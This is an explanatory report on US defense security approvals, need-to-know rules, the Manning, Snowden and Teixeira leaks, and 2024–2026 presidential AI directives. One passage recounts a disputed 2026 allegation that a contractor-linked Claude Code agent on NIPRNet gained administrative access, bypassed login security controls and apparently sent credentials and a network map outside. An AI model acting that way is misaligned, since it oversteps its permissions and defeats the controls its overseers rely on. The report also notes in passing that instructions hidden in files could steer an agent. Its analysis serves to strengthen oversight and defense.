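# Speed-of-Adoption Directives and the Competition Argument for Loosening AI Security Controls in US Defense

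## How US defense networks control what people and software may read

The US Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025, keeps its information on separate computer networks, sorted by how much harm a leak would do. Every new system must pass a set of checks, called security gating for short, before it may run on one of those networks, read data there or act on it. Since 2024, presidents and defense leaders have ordered the department to adopt artificial intelligence faster, and many of them argue that slow security approval gives China an advantage. Security staff answer that the approvals protect the American lead, because a rival can steal from or tamper with a carelessly connected system.

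Complaints about delay extend beyond AI. In early 2024 the Defense Innovation Board's *Building a DoD Data Economy*, a study by outside advisers to the secretary of defense, quoted a service member whose colleagues kept bringing in ideas for apps. The security office would ask "What if the Russians get into the database?" and everyone went back to pen and paper. The question was fair, but the unit seems to have lacked a quick way to answer it. By October 2026 senior officials were using harsher language. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported on a memo in which officials described outdated classification procedures as "endangering" the department's mission.

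Who can relax a check depends on where the check comes from. Only Congress can repeal a statute, though a statute may allow exceptions. A president can change an executive order or a presidential memorandum by signing a new one. Department policy, most of it in numbered instructions, is even easier to change because the department's own leaders issue it. The AI strategy of January 2026 also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

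### Authorization and testing

A new system first needs an authorization to operate (ATO), a senior official's formal decision to accept the risk of running it on a network. Accreditation is the process of assessment and paperwork that leads to an ATO. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), an instruction from the chief information officer, bars any system from starting to operate without a valid authorization.

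Getting a system authorized takes several steps. After some preparation, staff categorize the system by the damage that would follow if its data leaked, changed or became unavailable. They select security controls from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adjust them to the system and put them in place. An assessor then checks whether the controls work. The authorizing official receives the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with plans for fixing them. The official can then approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

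The authorizing official must work for the government, may not delegate the decision and may revoke the authorization at any time if the risk warrants it. If a system's risk is high or very high, the chief information officer of the military service or agency concerned must also review it and record whether they agree before the authorization is issued. A system can therefore hold an ATO and still be dangerous, in which case the signature shows which official accepted the risk.

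Under the Department of Defense instruction, technologies below the level of a whole system, such as a piece of software or an external service, need only an assessment, not an ATO of their own. This matters particularly for AI because a language model could plausibly be added to an already authorized system this way. If officials decide that the addition is a significant modification, however, the program must update its accreditation work.

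The ATO requirement is department policy. The process must satisfy the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), but its steps and signatures come from the instruction. National security systems are roughly those that handle classified information or serve military and intelligence missions. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*, a 2026 presidential memorandum, also requires these systems to meet or exceed NIST's standards unless the Committee on National Security Systems provides otherwise, which it can do without a vote in Congress. The committee's four members act through the chief information officers of the department, the intelligence community and the federal government and through a deputy of the National Security Agency's director. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it.

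Department leaders spent months vowing to "blow up" the 2022 framework, according to MeriTalk's *DoD unveils new cybersecurity risk management construct*, and in September 2025 they announced a successor built around automation and continuous monitoring. But the chart in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* pairs each of the five new phases with steps of the old framework, and "Authorize" remains as a step under the "Onboard" phase.

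A less dramatic way to save time is reciprocity, in which one organization accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, pressed for it in the Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), a memo that called for faster delivery and unchanged cybersecurity standards. MeriTalk reported that Hicks expected officials to reuse each other's tests "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great". The 2022 instruction goes further by barring a receiving organization from refusing to deploy a system if the department's top risk committee has accepted the risk on behalf of everyone.

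Reciprocity is policy throughout the department. It removes duplicate work and, in principle, does not weaken protection, provided the first assessment fits the second use. It also carries any mistake in the first assessment into later uses that rely on it. Reciprocity depends on officials being able to see one another's paperwork, and often they could not. Auditors from the DoD Office of Inspector General advised components to open up their records in eMASS, the department's system for authorization documents.

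Some testing happens within this process and some happens separately. A security assessment can establish that a system encrypts its data and keeps out unauthorized users, but not necessarily that a language model gives correct answers or ignores malicious instructions hidden in a document it has to summarize. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a department instruction, in force since September 8, 2026, that separately requires components to determine the risks of each AI use, verify performance before deployment and keep measuring it afterwards. This requirement is also department policy, as is the independence of security assessors. The 2022 instruction requires only an "appropriate" level of independence, which the authorizing official or a representative decides.

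### Connecting to a classified network

Once authorized, the system can join a network, and that network determines what the system can reach. NIPRNet carries unclassified but often sensitive traffic and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence.

The Pentagon grades commercial cloud services on a parallel scale of impact levels (IL), which determine what data a service may hold. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, while IL6 and IL7 cover classified data. The department's standard design for protecting its work in commercial clouds covers levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, according to Comply Defense's *Secure Cloud Computing Architecture*. Approval of a company's model at IL5 does not extend to IL6. The levels are department policy, so the department can change them.

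Data sometimes has to move between networks, for instance when analysts on a Secret network want public satellite images. The approved route is a cross-domain solution, a device or service that moves data between networks of different classification and inspects it on the way. Under the White House memorandum, which a president could change, the director of the National Security Agency tests these products and, through the committee, sets requirements for them. The department's own risk committee authorizes the connections, an arrangement the department could change itself.

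The most concrete evidence against the old procedures comes from the Defense Innovation Board, which found that in some situations the US Postal Service was still the fastest and most reliable way to transfer large amounts of data, and that copying files to hard drives or DVDs was the quickest way to combine data from different networks. Moving data on discs creates a risk of physical loss that a monitored gateway avoids. If the approved route is slow enough, people will find another, which may be less secure.

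### Who may read what

Access to a network does not entitle a person to read everything on it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, allows a person access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (commonly called having a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know.

The order defines need to know as a determination, made within the executive branch under the order's implementing directives, that a prospective recipient "requires access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function. A clearance alone is therefore not enough, and prospective recipients do not make the determination themselves. The order does not specify which official makes it. An earlier order, published in the Federal Register as *Access to Classified Information*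 (1995), gave the decision to "an authorized holder" of the information, meaning someone who already had it lawfully and could judge the request. On a computer network, whoever sets the permissions on a folder or database makes much of that judgment, perhaps long before anyone asks to read a particular file.

The need-to-know rule rests on an executive order, under a statute that leaves the president a good deal of freedom. A president can therefore lawfully set the rule aside, but a board inside the department cannot. In 1994 Congress told the president to establish binding procedures for access to classified information. The U.S. Code's *Access to Classified Information* (1996) lists the minimum contents of those procedures, one of them subject to exceptions "as may be permitted by the President". The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*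 described a practice of letting the executive branch set much of the policy in this field.

The order lets agencies waive the need-to-know requirement for historians and certain former officials after finding in writing that access is consistent with national security. In an emergency, an agency head may also disclose information to people who are not eligible for it, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but must keep the disclosure small and report it promptly. A decades-long technological competition does not fit easily under either exception.

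Some classified information is kept in compartments, which are open only to people specifically admitted to them. A special access program is one kind of compartment. Only a handful of officials, including the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary access rules would not protect it. The executive order sets these rules, but a separate statute on special access programs, which the order expressly leaves in force, limits how far a president could loosen them alone.

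Under the opposing principle, need to share, information should reach everyone who might use it, and anyone who withholds it must have a reason. This principle shaped the reforms that followed the attacks of September 2001. The Defense Innovation Board wanted a version of it, a "responsibility-to-provide" culture, to replace what it saw as an institutional bias toward systems security and data hoarding. The two principles differ less in written policy than in debate, since Executive Order 13526 also directs agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet its three conditions. The two camps disagree about who must give a reason by default, the person asking for information or the person withholding it.

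Least privilege is a similar rule for accounts. It gives a person or program only the access its current task requires, and it covers other actions as well as reading. For example, an account might be allowed to open a file but not delete it, or might lose its rights when a project ends. Least privilege is one of the controls in NIST's catalogue, so the department must follow it under its own policy and, for national security systems, under the presidential memorandum.

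### Agents, logs and human approval

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data so that it can carry out several steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. If someone asks for a summary of a unit's fuel problems, the agent might search three databases, open forty documents and draft a message to the supply office. It needs access to do this, and it usually gets that access in one of two ways.

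An agent can use its user's permissions. This is easy to set up because no one has to make new access decisions, and the agent can open whatever the user can. But most people have permission to read far more than they ever do, and a program that searches all of it strains the need-to-know principle in a way that a human reader never did. Alternatively, the agent can have its own account, which administrators can limit to a narrower set of files than its user has and switch off separately. Someone must then work out what the agent needs and keep its permissions current, and the department must be able to issue and track identities for software as well as people. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's shared network infrastructure,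 was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a modernized, department-wide identity and access system.

A disputed case from 2026 shows the risk of letting an agent borrow a user's login. WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that an employee of the consulting firm Accenture used a personal account to give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, login credentials for a coding environment on NIPRNet. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), the agent gained administrative access, bypassed the security controls of the normal login and appears to have sent the credentials and a map of the network to an outside website. According to Constantin's *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (2026), WIRED reported that the agent was on the network for two months. Accenture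 says an independent investigation found the allegations "to be without merit", and the department declined to comment on the status of its systems. If WIRED's sources are right, the breach did not require any official to loosen a rule, because controls that accepted the employee's login also accepted the agent using it.

Logs would let an investigator settle such a dispute. As with least privilege, the duty to keep them comes partly from NIST's catalogue, which includes controls for recording who did what on a system, and partly from the department's framework, which requires continuous monitoring. Logs are less reliable when an agent borrows a user's permissions, because they may show the user's name beside actions the user never saw. The instruction that Harper described also requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.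 Those records help trace a flawed program to its origin, but they do not show what an agent read.

Human approval is the last control on an agent and the one with the narrowest scope in these documents. The same instruction requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety, and treats all AI-generated code as "unverified input". It also forbids staff to put non-public code or configuration files into AI services that the department neither hosts nor has approved. These rules are department policy. The approval rule covers software development, so it does not apply to an agent that moves files or sends messages.

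From these controls come eight safeguards to check in each of the cases that follow:

1. A government official signed an authorization to operate before the system ran, and the authorization covers the AI model as well as the software around it.
2. Someone independent of the developer tested the system's security, and someone tested the AI on the task it now performs.
3. The system runs on a network and at an impact level that match its data, and data moves between classifications only through an approved cross-domain solution.
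4. Someone with the authority to decide has found that each reader needs the particular information, and compartments stay closed to people without specific admission.
5. Each account, including any that an agent uses, has only the access its present task requires.
6. Logs distinguish what an agent did from what its user did, and someone reviews them.
7. A person approves an agent's consequential actions before the agent takes them.
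8. Monitoring continues after approval, and an official can withdraw the authorization when the risk changes.

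## Information sharing after 2001 and the leaks that followed

The US government has already loosened its rules on classified information once this century. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators found that agencies had kept useful intelligence from one another, and the government gave far more people access to its networks. Chelsea Manning (2010), Edward Snowden (2013) and Jack Teixeira (2022 and 2023) later leaked large amounts of classified material while holding valid clearances. The official inquiries mostly point to missing controls and to supervisors who did not act, though people often cite the leaks as proof that sharing went too far.

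### The 9/11 Commission's remedy

The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the biggest obstacle to combining intelligence from all sources was resistance to sharing it. In January 2000, for example, the National Security Agency (NSA) held information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. The NSA had not distributed the information, so it was available only on request, and no one asked for it. In other cases, an agency distributed information only within a compartment or could not share it when asked.

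The 9/11 Commission blamed the need-to-know rule for poor information sharing between agencies. The rule works only if officials can predict who will need what, and an analyst cannot ask for a report without knowing that it exists. Agency staff also risked punishment for disclosing too much but not for withholding too much.

The commission's remedy combined wider sharing with controls on access to the data itself, not just to the network. Agencies would make their databases searchable across agency lines and write each report so that most readers could see some version of it without learning its sources. A reader who wanted more could request it through the network, which would grant or deny access by set rules and keep an audit trail of who had looked.

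In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress mandated steps to share terrorism-related information, as the Center for Public Integrity noted. The act also called for "role-based access", which would let people see little beyond what their work required, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), the record of a March 2011 hearing. A 2007 law then required military and intelligence agencies to install auditing on classified systems. By 2010, the military in Iraq had the sharing but little of the access limits or auditing.

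### Manning and the Secret network

Manning was an Army private who worked as an intelligence analyst at a base in Iraq. She copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and about 250,000 State Department cables from SIPRNet, the Secret-level network, and gave them to the website WikiLeaks.

SIPRNet had between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users at the time, according to *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), written testimony by the department's chief information officer and a senior intelligence official. It worked like a classified internet. Each organization chose what to post, and a search returned links to everything the user had permission to open. Some sites required a password, and Manning could read whatever was posted on the rest.

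Her job as an analyst in Iraq required reports on the war there, but not diplomatic cables about unrelated countries. Senator Susan Collins asked at the hearing how an analyst there could have had access to those cables. Patrick Kennedy of the State Department answered that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had asked for the cables and paid to put them on SIPRNet. The State Department thought it would be dangerous to decide, for each of 65 agencies, which private or lieutenant should see which cable, so it left that decision to the agency that received them. The Pentagon, in turn, let the owner of each site control access, and nobody seems to have decided whether a junior analyst in Iraq needed the cables.

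Limits on removable media would have made the copying much harder. Many agencies in the United States had blocked such media for a decade or more, but units in Iraq could still burn CDs to carry files between networks and to coalition partners. In 2008 the department had also begun installing monitoring software, the Host Based Security System, on its computers. By the time of the leak, about 40 percent of systems in the United States had it, but none in the war zone did, mainly because the networks there were "cobbled together" from different parts. Collins said her credit card company could spot an odd purchase almost instantly, while the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months. Thomas Ferguson, the intelligence official, told her that the focus in the war zone had been "speed and agility, so we took that risk".

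Supervisors also missed chances to prevent the leaks. *US v Pfc. Manning, Secretary of the Army 15-6* (O'Brien, 2012) collects press reports and testimony about the Army's own inquiry. Manning's direct supervisor had advised against sending her to Iraq after her outbursts at colleagues, but superiors reportedly ignored the advice because the unit was short of analysts. The general in charge of the inquiry also sent an officer a letter for failing to ensure that the secure room where Manning worked was properly certified. The Army eventually took action against 15 people.

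Two internal reviews that the secretary of defense ordered in August 2010 found that forward units relied too heavily on removable media, that responsibility for insider threats was unclear, and that the department could do little to detect unusual behavior on classified networks. The department then made some repairs quickly. Takai and Ferguson reported that by March 2011 it had disabled writing to removable media on about 88 percent of SIPRNet machines and placed the rest under strict controls, such as requiring two people for a transfer. It planned to finish installing the monitoring software by June 2011 and to issue 500,000 smart cards by the end of 2012, so that systems could check who was requesting each piece of data.

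President Obama addressed the rest of the government in October 2011 with *Executive Order 13587*. The order kept the goal of sharing classified information "immediately with authorized users around the world" and also required vigilant protection. Each agency with classified networks had to name a senior official for sharing and safeguarding, run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance, according to *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House issues order to plug future WikiLeaks* reported that the order also made the Defense Department and the NSA jointly responsible for setting technical standards and checking compliance. The agencies kept primary responsibility, so the result depended on how much each of them did. Homeland Security Today later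 reported that Government Accountability Office auditors had found the Defense Department's record on the reforms mixed.

The harm from Manning's leak is disputed. A 2011 government review concluded that the leak had little effect on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to The Washington Times (2017). But Kennedy told the senators that some foreign governments had become less willing to share information with the United States.

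### Snowden and the administrator's privileges

Nine months after Obama signed the order, Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii, began copying files in bulk from the agency's networks. Much of the public detail on his methods comes from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), a hostile account. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden, and they did not interview his NSA co-workers directly. Snowden and other critics denied the review's conclusions, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). Much of that dispute concerns his motives and honesty. The review's passages about which controls failed rest largely on the NSA's own forensic work and are more useful here.

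According to the committee, Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and from JWICS, the Top Secret network. Part of his job was moving large numbers of files between servers, which gave him a reason to be on those networks. He gave lists of page addresses to two ordinary download programs that administrators had on the network for legitimate work. He then went beyond what the job required, using his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal drives and persuading several colleagues to give him their security credentials.

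Snowden's copying set off no alert for abnormal traffic, because large transfers were normal for someone in his position. A fellow administrator noticed that his drive held far more than most people's and asked what he was doing, and Snowden gave an answer that fitted his duties. In 2013 he moved to an analyst's job with access to more documents. His new desk lacked the type of workstation he had been using to take files out, so he drove back to his old building after hours to use one.

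The House Intelligence Committee concluded that fairly simple changes would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA could have automatically detected the misuse of download programs, disabled removable media for staff who did not need it, and required two people for each transfer to such media. The Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, had already restricted removable media and introduced two-person controls on SIPRNet after Manning's leaks. The executive order had also given the NSA joint charge of technical safeguards for other agencies.

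The NSA drew up a list of security fixes called "Secure the Net", but many were unfinished in July 2014, and four were still unfinished in August 2016. That month the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges or fully put in place the technology to oversee them.

### Teixeira and the colleagues who knew

Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord and pleaded guilty in 2024. He worked in computer support for an intelligence unit at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod, and his job was to keep classified systems running. He needed a Top Secret clearance and access to JWICS to do that work, but he did not need to read intelligence about the war in Ukraine.

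The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that people in the unit mistook access to a classified system for a need to know what was on it. The unit gave its technicians intelligence briefings to help them understand the mission, which made it harder to challenge a technician who took an interest in the classified material. Small crews worked at night with little supervision, and no one monitored what they printed.

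Colleagues saw Teixeira taking notes on intelligence and viewing material unrelated to his work, and superiors told him to stop. Some members of the unit knew of as many as four suspicious incidents. A smaller number knew more and deliberately kept the details from security officials because they feared the officials might overreact. The inspector general judged that a proper report would probably have ended the disclosures several months earlier.

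The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It also reassigned the intelligence group's mission to other units. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* reported that the wing's commander lost his post and that the group's commander faced administrative action over the unit's culture and its compliance with policy.

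### Did sharing cause the leaks?

The view that sharing caused the leaks has some official support. Takai and Ferguson acknowledged that giving specialists quicker access to more information had made sensitive data more vulnerable. Without the sharing reforms, Manning would probably not have found the State Department's cables on SIPRNet. The department withdrew its database from that network after the leak.

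But the State Department kept sharing cables after the leak. In the period when it posted about 250,000 to SIPRNet, it sent 2.4 million to other agencies through other systems, and Kennedy said that this sharing continued at the same rate. The mass disclosure came from SIPRNet, the smaller channel, where hundreds of thousands of people could search and download with few checks.

Ferguson gave the senators a different explanation. He said the military had shared a lot of information with little monitoring or enforcement, and he wanted to strengthen protection rather than reduce sharing. His department had an interest in keeping its access. The Markle Task Force, which told the committee that the lesson was not to share less, also had an interest in continued sharing, because it had designed the kind of network that the 9/11 Commission recommended. Still, Ferguson was admitting a failure by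 his own department, the figures on monitoring software support his account, and monitoring clearly lagged behind access in Manning's case.

This explanation fits the later cases less well. Snowden took many of his documents from the NSA's internal network, so sharing between agencies does not explain how he got them. The NSA's monitoring could not distinguish his copying from his work, so the agency needed to restrict his privileges as well as watch him more closely. Teixeira's colleagues watched him but failed to report what they saw. In all three cases, wide access let one person take a great deal, and weak monitoring or reporting let them continue for longer.

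Role-based access would have helped, though perhaps less than its supporters hoped. Senator Joseph Lieberman presumed that it would have let Manning see much less, if anything. Takai and Ferguson warned that a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". Such a system might have blocked Manning's access to unrelated cables but still given her access to the reports on Iraq.

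Going back to strict need to know would also have carried risks. Collins recalled that a warning about the man who tried to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 had reached a US embassy but did not reach the National Counterterrorism Center in time. She credited information sharing with helping to stop a plot against the New York subway.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Commanders in Iraq accepted weaker checks in exchange for speed, starting with the networks that were hardest to monitor. Officials who want AI in use quickly face a similar temptation, and the data-release rule in the January 2026 AI strategy recalls the commission's impatience with withholding information. Snowden's case is especially relevant to AI agents because an alert for bulk copying is of little use when bulk copying is part of the job, as it was for him. The activity of an agent that searches databases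 all day would look much like his.

The comparison between these leakers and AI agents is weaker on motive. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira chose to take documents, and agencies rely on background checks, attentive colleagues and the threat of prison to deter or catch people like them. An agent could expose information without any insider choosing to leak it, if an administrator set its permissions too broadly or an outsider hid instructions in a file it read. Administrators can also confine an agent more tightly than an analyst, for instance by giving it a new account for each task.

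After 2001, the pressure to loosen controls came from an attack, and the 9/11 Commission could name information that agencies had withheld before it. Officials who cite competition with China as a reason to loosen AI security controls are warning of a defeat that has not happened, so they cannot identify a withheld file or delayed approval that caused it.

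## Presidential directives on military AI, 2024 to 2026

Under Joe Biden, presidential policy already included the warning that slow adoption of AI would cost the United States its lead. On October 24, 2024, Biden issued NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), limited what national security agencies could do with AI. Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and his administration published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that July. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance".

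The two memoranda give agencies orders, while the Action Plan only recommends steps. Their main clauses on defense compare as follows:

| | NSM-25 and its framework | AI Action Plan | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Act with "responsible speed"; propose faster procurement within 210 days | List military workflows to automate, then switch them to AI quickly | Eliminate "unnecessary barriers"; update procurement within 120 days |
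| Accreditation | Speed up "responsible approval" of AI and accreditation of systems that use it | No step specific to defense | No order that names it |
| Data sharing | Share AI tools between agencies, with controls on sensitive data | Transfer AI capabilities between agencies; expand classified computing | Start data and model exchanges across several enclaves within 120 days |
| Testing | Test high-impact AI in a realistic setting before use | Build a virtual proving ground; publish an intelligence standard on AI assurance | Submit standard testing methods and baseline security practices within 120 days |
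| Prohibited uses | Nine | No list for the military | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |

### Competitors and delay

In NSM-25, the White House warned that if the government failed to act with "responsible speed", it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" that were "working hard to catch up". The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* presented the memorandum as an effort to preserve any advantage over China and other nations by pushing more agencies to adopt AI.

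The Action Plan called slow adoption "the bottleneck" to realizing AI's potential, particularly in large, established organizations. That passage is about the wider economy, and its main example is health care, but the defense chapter applies the same thinking to the armed forces, which must "aggressively adopt" AI to keep their global preeminence. The plan also recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies regularly compare their use of AI with that of rival security establishments. Such comparisons could show whether the United States was behind, but not whether security reviews were the reason.

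By June 2026 the White House was blaming previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors deployed AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". This was more accusatory than Biden's warning about what the government might fail to do, because Trump blamed rules that already existed. NSPM-11 gives no example of a system that those rules delayed, and whether competition with China justifies looser security is a separate question.

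Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a "decisive shift" from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed. This describes the change in emphasis well but understates how much the earlier memorandum already called for agencies to move quickly.

### What counts as an unnecessary barrier

Biden gave the most direct order on accreditation in NSM-25. He told every agency that used AI on national security systems to take all appropriate and lawful steps to "accelerate responsible approval of AI systems" and the accreditation of systems that contained them. A group of chief AI officers was to look for ways to harmonize accreditation policy across agencies. A separate working group had 210 days to recommend faster ways to buy AI "while maintaining appropriate checks to mitigate safety risks".

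The Action Plan's defense chapter does not mention accreditation. However, the plan also recommends that the White House budget office and all federal agencies revise or repeal rules, guidance and policy statements that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". These could include the department policy that requires an authorization to operate.

In NSPM-11, the White House turned a similar phrase into an order, telling national security agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The memorandum defines eleven terms but not "unnecessary barriers", and it doesn't name any rule for agencies to remove. It tells agency heads to align their policies with the memorandum and review them every year, which in practice leaves each agency head to decide which barriers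 are unnecessary.

The law limits that discretion. Agencies must carry out NSPM-11 "consistent with applicable law", so the statute on federal information security still binds them, and the memorandum does not amend Executive Order 13526, which contains the need-to-know rule. The Pentagon's own instructions have less protection. Its leaders could skip repeat assessments of the same software, which reciprocity already discourages, or skip independent testing, which would remove a real safeguard. The memorandum's order to eliminate barriers does not distinguish between the two, but its separate demand for "rigorous" testing makes skipping independent testing harder to defend. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the department already had a board that could waive internal requirements. Another presidential memorandum, NSPM-12, deals with security accreditation.

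Security can also be a reason to move faster. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to update their procurement so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. The stated aim was to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. People who have much better AI tools at home than at work have a reason to bring them to work, as a contractor allegedly did in the disputed Accenture case. Giving them an approved model on a monitored network would be safer.

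### Sharing data and models across enclaves

NSPM-11's clause on exchanges comes closest to addressing what AI systems may read. The White House gave the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of war and energy, and the NSA director 120 days to "initiate joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave is a part of a network with its own protections and access rules. An exchange might, for example, let Air Force analysts find and use a model that an intelligence agency had trained for a similar task on a different network, instead of building their own.

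Biden's memorandum similarly sought to have several agencies share general-purpose AI systems "while still allowing for appropriate controls on sensitive data". NSPM-11's clause omits that phrase and requires only that the exchanges be "consistent with applicable authorities". The existing access rules should therefore still apply, and NSPM-11 elsewhere requires agencies to protect confidentiality. But the clause does not specify which enclaves to connect, who decides whether a user needs a particular dataset, or what records to keep. The 9/11 Commission's proposal for wider sharing addressed the last two.

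NSM-25 listed "data spillage" as a risk. If agencies share a model trained on classified information, it may reveal parts of that information on a network where it does not belong, either by accident or because someone has manipulated the model. A filter between networks can search documents for classification markings, but it cannot check a model this way because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, carry no such markings. Officials could keep each model at the highest classification of its training data, or exchange only models trained without classified data, but the clause requires neither.

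The White House's definition of "AI incident response" in NSPM-11 includes recovery from "data loss or spillage", but no order in the memorandum's public text uses the term. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could contain such an order.

The earlier memorandum had identified another risk to the need-to-know principle. The White House observed that AI had extracted hidden information from redacted and anonymized data, and told defense and intelligence agencies to consider whether their existing controls were adequate. It also told them to take account of "challenges associated with classification and compartmentalization" when they revised their AI policies. That phrase could mean that compartments make AI harder to use or that AI makes compartments harder to maintain. Agencies had to consider the subject under either reading until NSPM-11 rescinded the instruction without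 repeating it.

The Action Plan's data proposals mostly concern civilian science. For defense, the US government focused on where models run. It expected agencies to use AI with some of their most sensitive data and wanted data centers that could withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This protection keeps outsiders away from the machines but does not limit what data a model may open for an authorized user.

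### Testing and security practices

Biden's framework put its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI. A use of AI was high-impact if officials would rely mainly on the AI's output for a step that could create or worsen significant risks, for instance to national security, civil liberties or safety. The framework presumed that some uses were high-impact, such as classifying a person as a suspected terrorist or an insider threat.

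Agencies had to follow twelve practices before using high-impact AI. They had to write an assessment of its benefits and risks, test it in a realistic context, train its operators, provide human oversight and keep monitoring it afterwards. An agency was not to use a system unless testing showed that it worked and that its risks were under control. Someone outside the development team also had to evaluate the system, though only "to the extent practicable".

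The framework would have done less to control an agent that searches a classified database and drafts summaries. Such an agent would probably not count as high-impact, however many files it opened, unless its output became a principal basis for a risky decision. Rules on access were more likely to appear in the separate cybersecurity guidance that NSM-25 required from the NSA director within 150 days.

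The framework also let an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding in writing that the practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. The secretary of defense had to publish the number of waivers every year.

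It is hard to judge how much these rules slowed anyone down. Agencies had 180 days to begin following the practices, until late April 2025, three months into Trump's term. The complaint about "undue bureaucracy" in previous administrations fits the Pentagon's much older accreditation process better than the framework. Still, twelve practices, an annual inventory and a governance board at each agency would have meant a lot of work, and an official who wanted to field a tool that month could reasonably have seen them as another delay.

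The administration's Action Plan acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a research program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It also calls for the Pentagon to keep refining its existing guidance on responsible AI.

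NSPM-11 goes further by making assurance one of its four policy "pillars". It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. "Controllability", for example, is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. The memorandum gave defense and intelligence leaders 120 days to develop a joint strategy with "baseline AI security practices" and to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. It also calls for a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

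These duties are in tension with the order to deploy without delay, and the timetable favors deployment. Agencies had the same 120 days to start the exchanges, speed up procurement and write the security practices. The practices and testing methods then needed White House review before publication, but the exchanges did not have to wait for either, so an agency could comply with the memorandum and still open an exchange before the baseline practices were final. In Iraq, the Secret network had likewise filled with shared data before the monitoring software arrived.

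Under the assurance pillar, agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This guards against sabotage and against a supplier withdrawing its product in a dispute. It also means that a company needs permission to repair a fault in a deployed model if the repair is a material change, so slow approval could leave a known weakness in place. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects the four pillars to become requirements in government contracts. The memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

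### The limits that NSPM-11 removed

The biggest change between the two memoranda was in prohibited uses. The Biden White House's framework had barred agencies from using AI to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision in an immigration case. Agencies could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, or circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. The framework also kept a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The remaining bans were on using AI to suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, to discriminate unlawfully and, with some exceptions, to read people's emotions.

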